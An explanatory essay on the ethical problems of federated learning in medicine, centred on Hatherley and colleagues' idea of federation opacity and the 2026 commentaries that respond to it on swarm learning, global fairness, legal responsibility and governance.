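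That paper presented federated learning as a possible solution, since all the copies could learn from the same pool of data and stay identical. But Hatherley and Sparrow also warned that one model for everyone can be mediocre for many groups, or work best only for the largest. Hospital C faces this choice in the earlier example. Its own copy may suit its patients better but would learn from only 500 records, while a shared model would learn from 10,000, most of them from patients unlike its own. The preprint adds that in vertical federated learning the nodes receive different models, so variation between sites returns.

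### Models that change under their users

A shared model can still change over time. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a system that keeps learning can pick up dangerous associations after regulators have approved it. They cite a model that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a misleading pattern in its data. A system may also overwrite what it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An attack on its training data can affect all its later uses, whereas an attack on a fixed model's inputs affects only individual outputs.

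Even a beneficial update can confuse doctors. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details and receives a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a similar patient and receives a different one. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to tell why the new version of a model gives a different result for the same case. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, since an update can improve a model on average while making it worse for some patients.

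Experimental evidence supports part of this concern. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and coauthors, who found that updates disrupted people's sense of when to trust an AI system. The combined performance of people and AI dropped sharply, then recovered as users adjusted. The study did not examine federated learning, and Hatherley's claim that update opacity would prolong the recovery is a prediction.

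Federated learning could make it harder to find out why a model's answers have changed. If hospital A replaced its scanners, its new images could alter the shared model, and a doctor at hospital B might get a different answer for a familiar kind of case even though nothing at B had changed. Staff at B could not look at A's images to find the cause.

One remedy is to choose updates that preserve the old version's correct answers. Bansal and coauthors measure this with a compatibility score:

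$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 930. If the new version is right about 855 of the original 900, the score is 0.95. The update corrects errors for 75 patients but introduces errors for 45 whom the old version got right. Each hospital could calculate its own score without sharing records, which would be useful because a good overall score can hide a poor one at a small site.

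Hatherley notes that higher compatibility tends to mean smaller improvements, and that the score requires agreement on the right answer, which doctors lack for conditions such as sepsis. Developers could also issue a short report with each update, but this would be impractical if the model changed every other day, and general statistics would not explain a change in one patient's diagnosis. Common explanation tools describe only the current version. New ones could compare two versions, but would still approximate the model's reasoning and might give doctors false confidence.

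Hatherley argues that a model that changes differs from a human expert who changes their mind without saying why, because the model cannot answer questions about the change and may affect millions of decisions at once. Until better methods exist, Hatherley suggests that models simple enough for people to understand may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings. A federation could also freeze its model after training and release updates only after testing them at every hospital. Doctors would then face fewer surprises, but the model would adapt more slowly when patients or equipment changed.

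## How have other scholars responded?

Other scholars had objected before Hatherley and his coauthors that federated learning solves less than its supporters promise. A year before the preprint, Bak, Madai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Federated learning is not a cure-all for data ethics* that the technique leaves some of the ethical problems of using patient data unsolved. They did not oppose the technique, but argued that medicine would benefit from it only by acknowledging its limits. Two of the nine authors, Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert, had co-written a 2020 paper on secure and private federated learning for medical imaging.

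People call federated learning "privacy-preserving" because the records stay in the hospital. In their 2024 comment, Bak and colleagues criticised the common inference that the ethical and legal concerns have therefore shrunk or disappeared. They argued that where someone accesses the data matters less than whether each use meets shared quality criteria and is assessed afresh for the task at hand. A hospital's scans may be good enough for planning operations but too coarse for training a model to find early tumours, wherever they are kept.

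The American Journal of Bioethics prints its main articles with short replies from other scholars, called open peer commentaries. Ten accompanied Hatherley and colleagues' article in the August 2026 issue. In one, Bak and several new coauthors say the concept of federation opacity clarifies why some of the problems Bak and earlier coauthors listed in 2024 are more than familiar machine learning problems in a distributed setting. Another commentary takes a different view.

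### Familiar problems in a new setting

*Federated Learning is Still Machine Learning!* classes privacy, consent, continual learning and data labelling as challenges common to all machine learning models. It associates four others with centralised models: accountability and free riders, algorithmic bias, robustness, and the detection of rare diseases. The second list is more surprising, because Hatherley and colleagues say federation opacity creates distinctive difficulties for accountability and fairness between institutions.

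They could concede much of the first list. James, the patient whose records helped to train a beauty score, would have the same complaint if his hospital had sent them to a central database. In 2022, Hatherley and Sparrow were already worried about models that keep learning, in a paper that treated federated learning as a possible remedy. Labelling is a less clear case, because the developers of a central model can pay outsiders to label its data and a federation usually can't.

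Their best reply to the second list is that a problem can occur in both kinds of system and still be harder to fix in one. For example, a woman may have had scans at hospitals A and B. If A uses its scans of her for training and B keeps its own for testing, the model may do well on the test partly because it has already learned from her. If 200 of 1,000 test patients overlap in this way, and the model is right about 95 percent of them and 80 percent of the others, its measured accuracy would be 83 percent, but its expected accuracy for new patients would be only 80 percent. With all the records in one place, the developers could find and remove the duplicates. In a federation, each hospital would see only its own scans of her. The hospitals could find shared patients by comparing encrypted identifiers, but they would have to plan for this in advance and make sure the law allowed it.

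This reply compares federated learning with centralised systems, which have problems of their own. Peltonen and Chomutare write that centralised alternatives often worsen the gaps in governance, coordination costs and lack of trust that they met in their Nordic and Baltic network. They do not report building a centralised system alongside it, so this is a judgment from experience, not a measurement. Some of their findings also support Hatherley and colleagues. Every debugging session needed expertise at the site concerned, and work that one engineer could do in a centralised system took several coordinated teams.

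### Removing the central server

Bak and colleagues ask what happens to federation opacity when a network has no central server. Their example is swarm learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records, as in federated learning, but exchanges parameters directly with the other hospitals. A blockchain coordinates the network and, at set intervals, triggers the election of one hospital as temporary leader. The leader merges the updates and sends the new model to every hospital.

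In 2021, Warnat-Herresthal and coauthors trained models across several clinical institutions to detect COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia. These models performed better than models trained at each site alone.

A swarm has no single point of failure and no central party that everyone else has to trust. According to Bak and colleagues, this reduces the risks of poisoning and of attacks that extract patient information, without eliminating them. But the leader temporarily does the server's job of merging updates. If three hospitals shared the role equally over 90 rounds, each would merge the others' updates about 30 times. A dishonest hospital could use its turns to study those updates or alter the merged model, unless the network encrypted the updates and the other nodes checked the result.

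The blockchain also records which hospitals took part, when they sent their updates and whether they followed the agreed protocol. Like any such log, it doesn't record how good their data was. If a resident at hospital C had mislabelled 100 of its 500 scans, the record would look the same as if every label were correct. Bak and colleagues add that a ledger cannot determine who should investigate a harm or exclude a hospital, so the members need to decide this before training begins.

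Their solution is for each hospital to check its own data against shared criteria, such as how representative the records are and how well staff have labelled them. They suggest that distributed methods may have an advantage here, because the people who hold the data stay involved in judging it. That is a fair point, since a radiographer at C may remember that a scanner was faulty in March, which a distant developer with 10,000 files might never discover. Hatherley and colleagues could answer that staff can follow a shared rule in good faith and still apply it differently. If the rule was to label "large" nodules, staff at A might start at six millimetres and staff at C at eight, and both would report that they had complied. A more exact rule would prevent this, but someone has to notice the difference first, probably by comparing cases.

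Much of this proposal's benefit depends on the agreed standards, which an ordinary federation with a central server could also adopt. The authors also have some stake in the method. Seven of the eight disclose that they belong to a swarm learning project supported by the Volkswagen Foundation, and the eighth, Stefanie Warnat-Herresthal, is the first author of the 2021 study. Even so, they conclude that the rules around a network matter more than its architecture. They also object to separating the technical side of the problem from the ethical side, as they think Hatherley and colleagues do. For example, the technical choice of how to weight hospitals also affects whose patients count for more.

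*A Question of Benchmarking* also looks for lessons in decentralised networks and discusses zero-knowledge attestation. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, C could prove that it had computed its update from 500 records with the agreed program, which would stop it from simply claiming 5,000. But C could also invent 4,500 records, train on them as well and truthfully prove that it had used 5,000. To prevent that, a trusted party would have to certify each genuine record. The proof would still not show whether the labels were right.

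### Whose patients shape the model

Hatherley and colleagues' article focuses on fairness between institutions. Two commentaries with the same main title, "Whose Federation?", discuss fairness on a larger scale.

Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong (2026), in *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens*, accept Hatherley's analysis and apply it to networks that span rich and poor countries. They ask whose diseases the model represents best, which institutions have the resources to shape it, and who can tell whether taking part brings any real benefit. Because the opacity that makes these collaborations possible can also hide differences in influence between members, they see it as a matter of structural injustice as well as poor transparency.

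A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose hospitals in rich countries hold 95,000 chest x-rays, 95 of which show tuberculosis, and a hospital in a poorer country holds 5,000, of which 500 do. The poorer country's hospital supplies 84 percent of the tuberculosis cases but has 5 percent of the weight under Federated Averaging. A model that never detected tuberculosis would be right about 99.4 percent of the x-rays overall, but wrong about one patient in ten at the poorer country's hospital.

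Pooling the x-rays would not remove the imbalance, since each image would still count equally. Federation opacity only makes the imbalance harder to see, and hospitals could largely fix this by publishing how many cases of each disease they have. Hatherley and colleagues could welcome the commentary as an extension of their argument. But to show that federated learning makes global inequality worse, someone would have to compare it with central collection, in which poorer hospitals would also give up control of their records.

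Peltonen and Chomutare expect federations to concentrate power in already powerful institutions unless someone intervenes. Computing resources can differ widely, with a single graphics processor at one site and a large cluster at another. They propose tiers of membership, so that a hospital with useful data but no engineers could contribute to selected tasks with help from better-equipped partners. They also think that successful federations will mostly be regional, because their own depended on existing trust and similar regulations. If so, the worldwide networks that concern Viens and colleagues may be slow to arrive.

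*Whose Federation?* (Acevedo, AL-Louzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses excluded communities and the political economy of federated learning. Two of its sections are titled "Fairness between institutions is not enough" and "Federated learning is not compatible with open science". Leo Anthony Celi, one of its nine authors, also worked on the 2024 comment.

Hatherley and colleagues could reply to the first heading that they already look beyond institutions, since James is a patient with a complaint against his own hospital. The second heading fits well with federation opacity, because outside scientists cannot fully check a model without its data. But hospitals seldom publish the records they pool, either. Whether a project counts as open science depends heavily on who can access the records and on what terms, wherever they are kept.

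### Who answers for a federated model

Several commentaries deal with responsibility. *Many Hands, But Who Is In Control?* distinguishes two types of control gap in federated learning. Philosophers have long discussed a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems to have had enough control to be responsible for it.

European law raises a practical version of this problem. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, explains that the GDPR places the main duties on "controllers", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Responsibility can therefore extend beyond the hospitals even when the records stay there. If the hospitals, a research consortium and the server operator decide these things together, they may all be joint controllers. A cloud company that only follows their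 instructions has narrower duties. With so many organisations involved, it can be hard to establish which should respond when a patient asks to see their data or objects to its use.

Different members of a federation may have different legal duties for the same records. Hospitals usually replace patients' names with codes and keep a key that links the two. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that such records are not always personal data. Their status depends partly on whether the party processing them has access to the key. The GDPR might therefore apply to the hospital but not to an outside developer. Jacquemin advises hospitals and their partners to interpret the rules cautiously, to write agreements that divide up their responsibilities, and to let independent auditors examine the system.

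*Federation Opacity as Governance Opportunity* proposes a fiduciary model. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to put someone else's interests first. If the operator of the aggregation server owed this duty to patients, it would have a stronger reason to investigate a suspicious update from hospital C. But the operator would still need C's permission to look at the records, so Hatherley and colleagues could accept the proposal and also insist on a right of inspection.

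Agreements also need to cover what happens when a hospital leaves. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, a framework from September 2026, points out that the remedy may be unclear if a site withdraws after the server has merged that site's contribution into the model. The server can't simply subtract C's update from round 10, because every hospital computed its later updates from a model that already included C's. The framework recommends exit clauses and a record of each site's contributions.

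*Bridging the Ethical Gap* tries to reconcile federated learning with ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good practice in clinical trials. Trials offer a helpful precedent for inspection, because monitors visit hospitals and compare the reported results with patients' original records, which stay where they are. A federation could also send monitors to its members. Hatherley and colleagues might reply that this would be expensive for 50 hospitals on four continents, and that monitors who checked only a sample could miss a small batch of bad labels. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the data can't be inspected.

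The two remaining commentaries concern more specific dangers. *Defensive Discrimination and the Cyber-Bioethics of Federated Learning in Healthcare* discusses security and discrimination together. Protecting security can conflict with avoiding discrimination when a defence against poisoning discards updates from hospitals with unusual patients.

*Federation Opacity and the Risks of Recursion in High-Stakes Clinical Scenarios* uses the selection of transplant patients as its case study. Selection becomes recursive when a model's recommendations affect the data that trains its next version. Suppose surgeons operate only on patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 70 percent. One group's true chance is 80 percent, but the model predicts 60 because it was trained on very few such patients. Nobody in the group receives an organ, so the hospitals record no successful operations that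 could correct the error.

The same loop could occur with a centrally trained model. Its developers could at least see that the group had disappeared from the transplant records, whereas the developers of a federated model would depend on the hospitals to tell them. The hospitals could do so without sharing any records, by reporting how many patients from each group they had turned down.

### How much attention the ethics has received

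In the preprint, Hatherley and colleagues wrote that the ethical risks of federated learning in medicine had been underexamined. Reviews of the literature support this for some risks more than others. Jones and Barbereau (2026), in *Ethics In Federated Learning*, reviewed 27 papers and interviewed seven practitioners who were implementing the technique, in medicine or elsewhere. Privacy was the dominant concern, while accountability, fairness and transparency received comparatively little attention.

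There was also little literature on governance. *A scoping review of the governance of federated learning in healthcare* (Eden, Chukwudi and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 studies. Only seven specifically addressed that topic, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025). The team deliberately included studies of related techniques, such as ordinary machine learning, so these numbers do not show what share of federated learning research deals with governance. But they suggest that a hospital looking for guidance in mid-2025 would have found little written for its situation. Eden expected hospitals to need closer coordination, more complex contracts and better training for the staff who look after data at each site.

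Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, published a systematic review covering privacy and equity about six months before the commentaries came out. Jacquemin, who cites neither Hatherley nor Bak, followed in October, attributing the uneven coverage to a tendency to treat privacy as the most concrete and solvable problem in the use of data. The label "privacy-enhancing" can therefore make federated learning seem ethically settled. The label also draws attention to the risk that someone will identify a patient, although a model can disadvantage a minority group without identifying anyone in it.
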